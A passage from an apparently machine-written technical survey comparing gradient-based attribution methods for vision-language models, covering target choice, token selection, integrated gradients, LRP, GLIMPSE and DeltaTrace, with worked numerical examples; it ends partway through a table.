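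In the reply "York, about 60.", the slopes on the five tokens' own logits are 0.20, 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.05. The word "about" starts with the strongest signal, two and a half times that of "York", because the model gave it the lowest probability. Little of that signal may reach the image, though, since the choice between "about" and "around" probably has little to do with the chart.

Other quantities have different slopes:

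| Quantity for one token | Slope on its own logit | Slope on a rival's logit | Own slope at p = 0.5 | Own slope at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 1 − p | −p_v | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Probability | p(1 − p) | −p · p_v | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Raw logit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) | 1 | −p_v / (1 − p) | 1 | 1 |
| Logit minus that of one chosen rival | 1 | −1 for that rival, 0 for the rest | 1 | 1 |

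Only the log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole response, and the ablation effect measures the fall in that total. Their weakness is that a confident token's log-probability can barely rise but can fall a lot. Suppose "York" had a probability of 0.99 and "Leeds" had the rest, so their logits differed by 4.6. If hiding the legend removed that difference, the log-probability of "York" would fall by 0.68, but multiplying the slope of 0.01 by the difference of 4.6 predicts a fall of only 0.05. *HETA* makes a general version of this argument, using a function that has nearly zero slope at a point but changes a lot over a larger step.

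Like a log-probability, a probability changes less with the token's logit as it approaches 1, but it also changes less as it approaches 0. Summing probabilities stops one very improbable token from dominating the total, though the sum doesn't correspond to the probability of any text. Chen and colleagues sum probabilities in the formulas for EAGLE, their method for explaining generated tokens, although their text often calls these values logits.

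The raw logit doesn't shrink, but it can change without affecting the output. Adding 2 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a region that raised every logit equally would get credit for "York" without making it more likely. Published descriptions don't always make clear which quantity a method uses. Kang and colleagues describe their InputGrad baseline as the gradient of output logits in one place and the gradient of a log-probability in another. For a token with probability 0.99, the choice could change its weight in the total about a hundredfold.

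Subtracting a rival's logit removes the common shift, because $z_{\text{York}} - z_{\text{Leeds}} = \log (p_{\text{York}} / p_{\text{Leeds}})$. This suits a question such as "why York and not Leeds?", but a long response needs a rival for every token, and the choice affects the result. *HETA* criticises TDD, an earlier contrastive method, for scores that are highly sensitive to the choice of target and alternative. The approach is easier to justify when there are few alternatives. When a model wrongly answers "Yes" to a question about whether an object is present, Chen and colleagues attribute the probability of "No" instead, to find the regions that would support the correct answer.

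### Evidence for log-odds

The log-odds of a token compare it with all its rivals together. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, relate the two gradients by the identity

$$\nabla \log p = (1 - p)\, \nabla \log \frac{p}{1 - p}.$$

The gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The log-odds gradient with respect to the logits always has a length between 1 and 1.41, because the entry for the token itself is 1 and the entries for the other tokens add up to −1.

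Yu and colleagues study a different kind of attribution, which traces an output back to training documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from, and checked whether gradient methods could find those documents. In one set-up, with 50 documents per fact and many decoys that imitated the wording of the question, the simplest gradient method found 1% of the right documents. Switching from log-probabilities to log-odds raised this to 35%. Keeping log-probabilities but counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document gave 30%, and the two changes together gave 100%. They found that the tokens the model predicted most confidently in a document were often the ones that stated the fact.

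The factor $1 - p$ arises at the output layer, so it affects image attribution in the same way. One can use log-odds in a summed target by multiplying each token's log-probability by $1/(1 - p_t)$ and treating that weight as a constant, which still takes only one backward pass. In the ticket reply, the weights would be 5, 10, 2, 2.5 and 20.

The full stop gets the largest weight in the sum. Log-odds amplify tokens the model is confident about, whether that confidence comes from the image or from grammar. Yu and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only the top tokens, which took little extra compute because they needed the gradient for the model's weights. In a linear layer, that gradient is a sum of one term per text position, so a single backward pass gives a score for each position. A summed gradient for the image doesn't split up by response token in this way, so picking the ten tokens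 with the strongest image gradients would take a backward pass for each response token.

Very confident tokens also cause a numerical problem, because at 16-bit precision a probability of 0.9999 rounds to 1 and the weight becomes infinite. Avoiding this requires computing the probabilities at higher precision and capping the weights.

### Targets that ignore the chosen token

*Jacobian Scopes*, by Liu and colleagues, goes further and drops the chosen token from two of its three targets. The method applies to text models and explains one next-token prediction at a time. Let $h$ be the final hidden state at the position that makes the prediction, so that the logits are $z = Wh$ for a fixed matrix $W$. The method picks a direction $v$, differentiates the scalar $v^\top h$, and takes the length of the gradient at each input token. Each choice of $v$ requires one backward pass.

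Semantic Scope sets $v$ to the target token's row of $W$, which gives that token's raw logit. Temperature Scope sets $v$ to the direction of $h$, so it differentiates the length of $h$. This length scales all the logits together and so controls how sharply the distribution peaks. Liu and colleagues show that if the relative sizes of the logits stay fixed, attributing this length ranks the inputs in the same order as attributing the entropy, which Gröpl and colleagues differentiate for images.

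Fisher Scope looks for the inputs that move the whole predicted distribution. The natural measure of such a movement is the KL divergence between the distributions before and after a change. It can't serve as a target directly, because it is zero when nothing has changed and can only rise from there, so its gradient at that point is always zero. Liu and colleagues use its curvature instead. The matrix

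$$\mathcal{F} = W^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)\, W$$

describes how fast the distribution changes as $h$ moves in each direction, and $v$ is the direction in which it changes fastest. The model's own output is enough to compute $\mathcal{F}$, without any further pass through the network. Using 256 directions instead of one improved the results only slightly, at 256 times the number of backward passes.

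Liu and colleagues tested the methods by deleting the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of input tokens and measuring the fall in the log-probability of the correct next word. They used six models on two tasks, predicting the last word of a story passage and translating from German to English. The better of Fisher and Temperature Scope beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients, an older method, clearly won in translation with Gemma-3 4B.

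The gaps were often small. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on story passages, the average change in log-probability was −1.32 for Fisher and Temperature Scope, −1.30 for the target's logit and −0.26 for randomly chosen tokens. The difference was larger for Qwen2.5 3B, at −1.55 for Temperature Scope and −1.34 for the target's logit. Surprisingly, a method that ignores the target does as well as one that uses it, even though the test measures the target's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the inputs that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on.

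The results cover text inputs and single predictions, and the targets compared did not include log-probabilities. Extending the methods to a whole response raises the problem of cancellation again. The direction in Fisher Scope has no natural sign, since $v$ and $-v$ describe it equally well. Summing $v_t^\top h_t$ over positions would therefore make terms cancel or reinforce each other depending on arbitrary signs, and only the random-sign estimate, or one pass per position, would give a well-defined total. Temperature Scope has a definite sign and would extend more easily, but it would credit regions for making the model confident, even in a word other than the one it wrote.

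### Leaving out tokens that language settles

Xing and colleagues use their comparison between the real image $I$ and a fully blurred copy $\tilde I$ to leave out the tokens that follow from the text alone. It takes one extra forward pass and gives a log-likelihood ratio for each token:

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde I, q, y_{<t}).$$

They keep the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold, except the first token, and sum the log-probabilities of those alone. The ratios of all the tokens add up to the ratio for the whole answer. With invented probabilities for the blurred chart, the ticket reply would look like this:

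| Token | Probability with the image | Probability with the blurred image | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| York | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| , | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| about | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.48 |
| . | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

A threshold of 0.5 would remove "about", the token with the strongest starting signal. It would keep "York" and "60", but the rule that excludes the first token would then remove "York". Xing and colleagues exclude the first token because it often determines the structure of the sentence, so its probability tends to drop whatever the image shows. This makes sense for their answers, which are full sentences such as "The ears of the dog are erect." The rule should not apply to terse replies, where the first token may be the answer.

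In a reasoning response, the selection tends to keep the words that first describe the image and drop the final answer, which those words have made nearly certain. That is appropriate for attributing the whole response, but someone explaining the final answer can't rely on the selected tokens to include it.

Using LLaVA-1.5 and three sets of visual questions, Xing and colleagues compared their selection with the joint probability of the whole answer and with keywords picked by a standard tagging tool. The deletion score tracks the output as pixels disappear in order of importance, so lower is better. The insertion score tracks it as pixels return to a blurred image, so higher is better.

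| Question set and score | Selected by the ratio | Whole answer | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP, deletion | 0.366 | 0.403 | 0.367 |
| MMVP, insertion | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.809 |
| MMStar, deletion | 0.292 | 0.286 | 0.302 |
| MMStar, insertion | 0.953 | 0.906 | 0.931 |
| CV-Bench, deletion | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.402 |
| CV-Bench, insertion | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.899 |

Summing over selected tokens beat summing over the whole answer on four of the six scores and lost by tiny margins on the other two. The largest gain was 0.047, on MMStar insertion. The choice of stand-in image mattered more. Using a blank image instead of a blurred one lowered the insertion scores by 0.13 to 0.17, though the stand-in image is also used outside token selection, so the drop isn't all due to a poorer choice of tokens.

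Several things limit how far these figures apply to a summed gradient. Xing and colleagues search for a mask over many steps, so their figures show how the target affects that search, not how it affects a single backward pass. Their answers are short, so there are fewer irrelevant tokens to remove than in a long reasoning response. They also describe the two scores using the model's "output scores" but don't say whether these cover the whole answer or only the selected tokens. Using only the selected tokens would favour their method.

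They also filtered the questions, keeping those where the image clearly affected the answers of all the models they tested. This left 35% of MMVP, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench. Before filtering, about a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's answers on MMVP lost less than 30% of their probability when the image was blurred. Xing and colleagues note that their search may not work for such answers, because the original and blurred images give similar scores. Gradient maps also need this check. Once rescaled for display, the map for an answer that barely used the image looks like any other, so it is worth computing the ratio for the whole answer even if one selects no tokens.

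### Language priors as an objection to gradients

Chen and colleagues argue that language causes deeper problems for gradient methods. They write that methods that aggregate token scores "remain confounded by textual priors", and that the result depends on the choice of tokens. Choosing tokens that the text alone determines may distort the map. They describe EAGLE, which searches for the regions that best support the chosen tokens, as token-agnostic.

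A token that doesn't depend on the image can't distort either method, because its gradient with respect to the image is zero, and in EAGLE it adds the same constant to the score of every set of regions. Distortion comes from tokens that depend on the image slightly and in no useful way. Suppose a response of 2,000 tokens has 100 visual tokens, each with a gradient of length 1 for some region, and 1,900 others, each with a gradient of length 0.1 for that region, pointing in unrelated directions. The 1,900 small gradients mostly cancel, so their vector sum has a length of only about 4.4. The sum of the 100 visual gradients has a length between 10, if their directions are also unrelated, and 100, if they all agree.

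Cancellation helps here, and the remedies for it can do harm. Adding up lengths gives 190 for the language tokens and 100 for the visual ones, so most of the region's score would be noise. Adding up squared lengths, as random signs do, gives 19 against 100. For long responses, token selection is therefore most important when the score adds up the lengths of separate gradients.

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent evidence that neighbouring words blur each other's maps. It studies methods that read a score for each word directly from the hidden states of the vision tokens, without gradients. In these methods, the map for a word can share patterns with the maps for earlier words, including punctuation. To correct this, the paper's method computes a map for every earlier word, combines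 these into one context map, and subtracts it, scaled to best fit the current map. This correction and a step that averages over several versions of the image together raised the overlap between maps and the objects named from 39.1 to 44.5 on image captions with Qwen2-VL-2B. However, overlap with an object doesn't establish that the model used it. Applying the same correction to gradients would need a separate backward pass for every earlier word.

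Gradient maps depend on which tokens are chosen, and so do maps from other methods. EAGLE's objective is also a sum over chosen positions, and a map for "York" should differ from a map for "60" under any method. The ablations in the main text of Chen and colleagues' paper vary the objective and the number of regions, so they don't test the claim that a poor choice of tokens harms gradients more.

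Chen and colleagues' third objection is that Xing and colleagues' test, which compares a token's probability with and without the image, is unreliable because the probability can rise and then fall as parts of the image appear. In the ticket chart, suppose that "60" has a probability of 0.3 with no image, 0.9 with the axis and bars visible, and 0.3 again once the misprinted "70" is also visible. The log ratio would be zero, so the selection would drop the token even though two parts of the image affect it. The effects cancel as they do in region A, but between regions instead of between tokens.

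The objection covers one kind of error. A ratio near zero doesn't prove that the image is irrelevant, but a large ratio is good evidence that it matters, provided the blurred image is a fair stand-in for no information. Selection by ratio is therefore more likely to leave out a relevant token than to include many irrelevant ones. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of test in their own evaluation, where they single out "sensitive tokens", whose scores change by more than 0.2 when the entire image is masked.

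Their alternative adds regions in order of importance and sums how far the token's probability rises above its lowest point along the way. This would catch the dip and rise in the example. But it needs the order first, and with 64 regions EAGLE takes 2,080 model runs to find that order, while the ratio needs one extra forward pass.

A safeguard that takes less compute is to make two maps, one for the whole response and one for the selected tokens. Both use the same forward pass with the real image, so the total is two forward and two backward passes, or about six forward passes by the rule of thumb. If the maps agree, the choice of tokens made little difference for that response. If they differ, a few more backward passes, each for a single sentence, can show which part of the response accounts for the difference.

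## Ways to turn the backward signal into a score for each region

The backward pass from the summed target gives a gradient vector at every vision token, and the earlier pseudocode turned each vector into a score by taking its length. Other methods multiply the gradient by the input, average gradients from several passes, or change the backward pass. The choice of method determines whether scores can be negative, whether they add up to a change in the log-probability of the response, and how much compute they take.

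### Gradient norms and gradient times input

Let $g_i$ be the summed gradient at vision token $v_i$. The gradient norm is

$$s_i = \|g_i\|_2.$$

The score $s_i$ measures how sensitive the summed target is to small changes in the token. Moving the token a tiny distance $\delta$ changes the target by at most $\delta s_i$, and the change is that large only when the token moves along the direction of $g_i$. Covering the token's part of the image may move it in a quite different direction.

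Other norms can rank regions differently. A gradient of (3, −4) has an L2 norm of 5, an L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of 7 and a largest absolute entry of 4, while a gradient of (5, 0) scores 5 on all three. One backward pass is enough for any of these norms, but it sums the gradients of the response tokens, which may cancel each other before the norm is computed.

Several researchers have used gradient norms for one generated token at a time. *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) backpropagated from a model's own response to the input embeddings. In its example of a fabricated number, "12", the image had very little influence on the digits. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (CVPR 2026), Wang, Shen and colleagues differentiate the logits at each generation step. They take the L1 norm of the gradient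 for every vision token, prompt token and earlier output token, sum the norms within each group, and use the totals to strengthen the image's influence on the next token.

Gradient times input keeps the sign:

$$s_i = g_i \cdot v_i.$$

This dot product estimates how much the summed target would fall if the image token were set to zero, assuming the model is linear. For the earlier function $a^2 + 3b$ at $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, it gives 18 and 3, while the true falls are 9 and 3. One backward pass is enough here too. Because a dot product distributes over a sum, an image token's score for the whole response equals the sum of its scores for each response token, so opposing effects offset each other.

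The result depends on what zero represents. Image models usually rescale colours so that zero is a middling shade, which means a mid-grey axis line would score zero at the pixel level however large its gradient. For vision tokens, the zero vector doesn't correspond to any particular image. An alternative is to multiply the gradient by the token's difference from a reference, $g_i \cdot (v_i - v_i^0)$, where $v_i^0$ is the token from a blurred copy of the image. This takes one more run of the vision encoder and no extra runs of the language model.

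### Averaging over several inputs

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, replaces the gradient at the actual input with its average along a straight line from a reference input $x^0$:

$$A_i = (x_i - x_i^0) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(x^0 + \alpha (x - x^0)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The scores are signed and add up to $F(x) - F(x^0)$. In the example, moving from (0, 0) to (3, 1) raises the slope for $a$ steadily from 0 to 6. The average slope of 3 times the change of 3 in $a$ gives a score of 9, the correct fall. The score for $b$ is 3, and the total of 12 matches the change in the function.

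A computer approximates the integral with $m$ steps. Ten steps at $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$ give an average slope of 3.3 and a score of 9.9 for $a$. Comparing the total score (here 12.9) with the measured difference (12) shows whether there are enough steps. Each step requires a forward-backward pair. By the earlier rule of thumb, 17 steps take as much compute as removing 50 regions one at a time, so when there are few regions, integrated gradients loses the compute advantage that a single pass has over removal.

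Blending an image with a blurred copy gives partly blurred images as intermediate inputs, which are reasonable to show a model, but blending vision tokens directly can produce vectors that the encoder would never output.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $m$ copies of the input with random noise $\varepsilon_j$ added:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla F(x + \varepsilon_j).$$

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which helps when the gradient fluctuates rapidly. The function $x + 0.1 \sin(100x)$ is always within 0.1 of $x$, yet its slope varies between −9 and 11. Averaging the slope over noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives almost exactly 1, which is the trend that matters for larger changes. Averaging doesn't help with $a^2$ at $a = 3$, where the average slope is still 6 and the predicted fall from setting $a$ to 0 is still 18, although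 the true fall is 9. SmoothGrad takes $m$ forward-backward pairs, the same as integrated gradients, but its scores don't add up to a particular change. The scores are signed if the final step is a dot product and unsigned if it is a norm.

Both methods work with a summed target, since each step or noisy copy still needs only one backward pass for the whole response.

### Attention weights times their gradients

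A different approach stops the backward pass at the attention weights. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, designed it for models that combine images and text. Let $A_\ell^h$ be the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, with one row for each position that reads and one column for each position it reads from. Let $g_\ell^h$ be the gradient of the target with respect to that matrix. For a model with a single sequence, the method computes

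$$\bar A_\ell = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(g_\ell^h \odot A_\ell^h\big), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A_\ell R,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The relevance matrix $R$ starts as the identity, so each token is relevant only to itself, and the update runs through the layers in order. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, describes the more general version, which keeps separate matrices for relevance within and between modalities.

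In one attention head, the output at position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} V_j$, where the value vector $V_j$ is the content that attention carries from source $j$. If the gradient at that output is $m_i$, the gradient on $A_{ij}$ is $m_i \cdot V_j$, so the product of the weight and its gradient is $m_i \cdot (A_{ij} V_j)$. This is gradient times input, applied to the content that position $i$ took from source $j$. It doesn't credit whatever caused position $i$ to attend to $j$. In the ticket chart, the legend's orange patch might direct attention to the orange bars, but this step would credit only the bars for the content read from them.

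Clipping removes evidence against the response. A summed target still takes one backward pass, but clipping makes its map differ from the sum of the maps for individual tokens. Opposing gradients cancel before the clipping, and the matrix products then mix the effects of different response tokens.

The relevance map has some of the same oddities as attention. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) notes that attention weights from single layers don't reliably show which tokens matter, because each layer mixes information from the one before. The paper therefore computes Chefer and colleagues' maps for each output token, but still finds that a few image tokens receive a disproportionate share of the relevance, in a similar pattern across meaningless images and questions. A region containing such a token could rank highly whatever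 it shows. Comparing the map with one for a blank image would reveal this.

Two recent methods combine attention and gradients for one output token at a time. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) presents Grad-ELLM for text-only models. Grad-ELLM uses essentially the product above at the position that predicts the next token, but replaces the attention weights with query-key similarities rescaled to between 0 and 1, because the softmax puts most of its weight on a few tokens. *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses LVLMs-Saliency, which also combines attention weights with their gradients, to detect fabricated content.

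### GLIMPSE

GLIMPSE, by Shen, extends Chefer and colleagues' method to a whole response. It starts with the same clipped product, $G_\ell^h = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_\ell^h \odot A_\ell^h)$, but takes the gradient of one response token's logit and weights the heads unequally:

$$c_\ell^h = \frac{\operatorname{sum}(G_\ell^h)}{\operatorname{sum}\big(\max(g_\ell^h, 0)\big)}, \qquad w_\ell^h = \mathrm{softmax}_h\big(c_\ell^h / \lambda\big).$$

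Here "sum" adds all the entries of a matrix, and $\lambda$ sets how evenly the heads share the weight. The fraction is the head's average attention weight at the places where more attention would raise the logit. Doubling all of a head's gradients leaves the fraction unchanged, so the size of the gradients affects the result only through $G_\ell^h$. GLIMPSE then adds the weighted heads, $E_\ell = \sum_h w_\ell^h G_\ell^h$, and rescales each row of $E_\ell$ to sum to 1.

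The next stage combines the layers. Each layer's weight $\alpha_\ell$ is proportional to the total absolute size of its attention gradients, after summing over heads, multiplied by a factor $e^{\lambda_d (\ell + 1)}$ that favours later layers. The weights of all the layers add up to 1. Starting from the identity, the relevance matrix follows

$$R \leftarrow R + (I + \alpha_\ell E_\ell) R.$$

At Shen's setting of $\lambda_d = 0.2$, in the 64-layer model he tested, the depth factor weights the last layer about 300,000 times as heavily as the first, and the last 20 layers receive 98% of the total weight. The ablation results are consistent with this: using only the last 20 layers lowered one measure of similarity to human attention from 1.014 to 0.984, whereas removing the depth factor lowered it to −0.210.

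The update also gives little weight to indirect routes. It doubles $R$ at every layer. Dividing out this common factor doesn't change the final map, and it leaves each layer adding only $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_\ell E_\ell R$. Routes with a single attention step then contribute a total of 0.5 to each row, and all longer routes together contribute at most 0.15. In the earlier response where "Orange marks 2025" leads to "York", the legend influences "York" mainly through "Orange", so this method would probably understate that influence.

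The last stage averages the maps of the response tokens. For the image map, the weight of token $t$ is

$$\beta_t = \frac{p_t\, a_t}{\sum_k p_k\, a_k},$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability and $a_t$ is its average relevance to the prompt tokens. The token's relevance to the image isn't part of this weight. GLIMPSE uses it instead in a second map, which scores the words of the prompt. Multiplying by $p_t$ has the opposite effect to differentiating log-probabilities, which gives confident tokens a weaker signal. In the reply "York, about 60.", the full stop has the largest $p_t$, so the image map relies on $a_t$ to keep punctuation from dominating.

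With one backward pass per generated token, the method takes five for the ticket reply and 2,000 for Kang and colleagues' typical reasoning response.

Shen evaluated GLIMPSE on Qwen2.5-VL 32B in two ways. The first measures how similar its maps are to human attention, using VQA-HAT, a set of maps that people made by sharpening the parts of a blurred picture they needed to answer a question. Shen kept the open-ended questions with at least three human maps and averaged the maps. Normalized Scanpath Saliency (NSS) averages GLIMPSE's standardised scores over the 5% of locations with the most human attention, and rank correlation compares the two maps as a whole. The second evaluation tests faithfulness with deletion and insertion scores computed from the likelihood of the model's own response.

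| Map | NSS | Rank correlation | Deletion, top 15% (lower is better) | Insertion, top 15% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.015 | 0.813 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 | 0.872 | 0.124 |
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 | 0.943 | 0.120 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 | 0.802 | 0.170 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 | 0.718 | 0.276 |
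| Human maps | – | – | 0.707 | 0.344 |

GLIMPSE had the best result among the automatic methods in both evaluations, but its improvements of 71% in NSS and 46% in rank correlation are in similarity to human maps. The human maps beat GLIMPSE on deletion and insertion at all three cut-offs Shen reports (5%, 15% and 30%), although the people who made them knew nothing about the model. Shen also gives an example in which GLIMPSE's map differed from the human one but the model answered correctly. Asked what type of tennis court a picture showed, people looked at the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the clay and the lines.

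Shen evaluated the ablations only on human similarity and reports the settings that scored best, so the depth factor and token weights may suit human attention better than they suit the model. Most of the advantage in rank correlation came from the token weights. Without the weights for confidence and prompt relevance, GLIMPSE scored 0.182, close to the 0.171 for Chefer and colleagues' method on the last 12 layers, for which Shen averaged the token maps equally. Removing those weights also eliminated about half of the NSS gain. The comparison didn't include gradient times input, integrated gradients or any method with changed backward rules.

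### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Plain gradients often give noisy maps in transformers, as Kang and colleagues found with their pixel gradient. Shen attributes the noise to gradients that fluctuate strongly from layer to layer. Some operations also cause systematic errors in gradient times input.

Gradient times input can overcount when a model multiplies two signals that both depend on the image. An attention head, for example, multiplies a weight by a value, and both can depend on the image. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the output is 2, but gradient times input assigns 2 to each, for a total of 4. The $a^2$ example gave 18 instead of 9 for the same reason. Many language models also multiply two signals in their feed-forward blocks, using one to gate the other.

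Normalisation layers divide a vector by its overall size, so doubling the vector doesn't change the output, and the gradient-times-input scores of its entries always add up to zero. For example, suppose the vector is (3, 4), whose length is 5, and the output is the first entry divided by the length, 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and multiplying by the input gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384. The second entry's score is as large as the first's, with the opposite sign, even though the output is the first entry rescaled. Treating the length as a constant changes the gradient to (0.2, 0) and the scores to 0.6 and 0, so the first entry gets all the credit, as one would expect.

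These errors occur in each of a model's dozens of layers, so the final scores have no fixed relation to the output. The softmax in attention adds further distortion because its gradients are close to zero when almost all the attention weight is on one source, as they are at the output when the model predicts a token with high confidence.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids these errors by changing the backward rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains its principle, conservation. Relevance starts as the output logit, and each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs, so the total stays the same at every layer. Relevance passes through an activation function unchanged, which amounts to replacing the derivative $f'(x)$ with the ratio $f(x)/x$. For $a^2$ at $a = 3$, the ratio is 3, and multiplying by the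 input gives the correct 9. Early versions for transformers applied the LRP rules only inside attention and left out the feed-forward blocks.

AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), a paper on time series, writes an efficient form of it as

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z,$$

where $z$ is the output and $\widetilde{\nabla}$ is a gradient with changed slopes at the activation, attention and normalisation layers. One can produce such slopes by holding some quantities constant in the backward pass:

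```
# hold(z) returns z, but the backward pass treats it as a constant

normalised = x / hold(rms(x))                 # normalisation
activated  = x * hold(f(x) / x)               # activation function
output     = attention(hold(q), hold(k), v)   # attention, values only
```

The last line gives all the credit for attention to the values. In the example with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4, the value gets 2 and the weight gets nothing. Shen's summary of AttnLRP describes this rule, but Achtibat and colleagues' own formulation gives half the credit to the values and sends the other half back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so the value and the weight get 1 each. Under this second rule, the legend's orange patch can receive credit for directing attention to the orange bars.

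*LibraGrad* (2024) aims to improve existing gradient methods by pruning and rescaling parts of the backward pass, which correspond to the same two remedies of cutting one route or sharing the credit between routes. On MLP-Mixer-L, an image classifier without attention layers, the correction raised the faithfulness scores of gradient times input by 21% to 28%, so attention can't be the only source of the problem.

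These methods still need only one backward pass for a summed target. The changed slopes come from the forward pass and don't depend on which token is the target, so the scores for the summed target equal the sum of the scores for each token. Shen writes that LRP methods need more computation, but in timings by Kang and colleagues on Qwen3-VL, AttnLRP took 2.60 seconds per 10 tokens and the pixel gradient took 2.80.

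LRP scores are signed, and under strict conservation they add up to the logit. The logit doesn't measure a change in the output, and it can rise without affecting any probability. The scores can therefore rank regions, but their total doesn't correspond to the effect of removing the image.

### Secant slopes

*DeltaTrace* runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-text token. It uses the difference in the summed target, $\Delta F$, as the total to divide up.

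An ordinary backward pass uses the slope of the tangent at the original input. DeltaTrace uses the secant, the straight line through the two points the model actually reached. For an activation that takes $a_0$ to $h_0$ in the reference run and $a_1$ to $h_1$ in the original run, the two backward steps are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = f'(a_1)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}, \qquad m_a = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}\, m_h,$$

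where $m$ is the running slope. If the two inputs are equal, the method falls back on the derivative. For $a^2$ moving from 0 to 3, the tangent slope is 6 and the secant slope is 3, so the secant gives exactly 9. The ratio $f(x)/x$ in LRP is also a secant slope when $f(0) = 0$, but it always starts from zero instead of a point the model reached.

In attention, the weights $P$ and the values $V$ both change between the runs. DeltaTrace splits the change in the output $Y = PV$ as

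$$\Delta Y = \bar P\, \Delta V + \Delta P\, \bar V,$$

where the bars denote the average of the two runs. Suppose a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and a value rises from 1 to 5. The output rises from 0.2 to 3.0, a change of 2.8. The value's share is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and the weight's share is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which add up to 2.8. Slopes from the original run alone would give 2.4 and 2.0, a total of 4.4.

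The exact total can be divided between the weight and the value in more than one way. The value's share is 2.4 if the weight changes first and 0.8 if the value changes first. DeltaTrace averages the two results, which is a reasonable convention.

The softmax has its own rule. If a probability goes from $p_0$ to $p_1$, DeltaTrace uses the logarithmic mean

$$\ell = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{\log p_1 - \log p_0}.$$

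The slope on each attention score is then $\ell_i (m_i - \bar m)$, where $m_i$ is the incoming slope for source $i$ and $\bar m$ is the $\ell$-weighted average of these slopes. Subtracting the average accounts for the fact that raising one attention weight lowers the others.

The same rule at the output layer largely solves the problem of confident tokens. In the earlier example, hiding the legend lowered the probability of "York" from 0.99 to 0.5 and raised that of "Leeds" from 0.01 to 0.5. Using the ordinary slope gave a fall of only 0.05 in the log-probability of "York", but the true fall was 0.68. The logarithmic means of the before and after probabilities are 0.717 for "York" and 0.125 for "Leeds", which sum to 0.842 and give a slope of 1 − 0.717/0.842 = 0.149. Multiplying this slope by the logit difference of 4.6 gives 0.68.

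At the bottom of the network, the score for token $i$ is the running slope times the change in the token's embedding, and the scores add up to the measured change:

$$A_i = m_{e_i} \cdot \Delta e_i, \qquad \sum_i A_i = \Delta F.$$

Every operation's rule reproduces the change in its output from the changes in its inputs, so each backward step redistributes the same total. The backward pass starts with $\Delta F$, so the scores sum exactly to $\Delta F$. Tokens that are the same in both runs score zero.

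The calculation takes two forward passes and one reverse pass, equivalent to about four forward passes by the rule of thumb. The reverse pass can process attention in small blocks, but it needs an extra sweep over each row to compute $\bar m$ first.

DeltaTrace's experiments cover only text tasks. For an image, the reference run could use the vision tokens of a blurred copy. In a model like Qwen3-VL, one would also have to add the contributions from the features that enter at later layers. The scores would then add up to the effect of blurring the entire image, but a region's score may not equal the effect of blurring that region alone. Suppose a response needs both a chart's legend and its bars, and its log-probability falls by 1 whether one or both are blurred. An even split would give each region a score of 0.5, which is half the effect of blurring it alone.

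### From vision tokens to regions

The final step combines the token scores within each region. Summing is the natural choice for signed scores that add up to a total, because the region scores then add up to the same total. Positive and negative scores inside a region cancel, which is right for measuring the region's net effect. In a test on questions that require several facts, DeltaTrace instead ranks sentences by the sum of only their positive scores. This finds supporting evidence but ignores any opposing evidence in the same sentence, and the sentence scores no longer add up to the measured change.

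For norms, the choice has no such basis and can change how the regions rank. The table gives invented scores for five regions of the ticket chart. To keep the arithmetic simple, all tokens in a region have the same score.

| Region | Tokens | Norm of each token | Sum | Mean | Root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legend | 12 | 1.0 | 12 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
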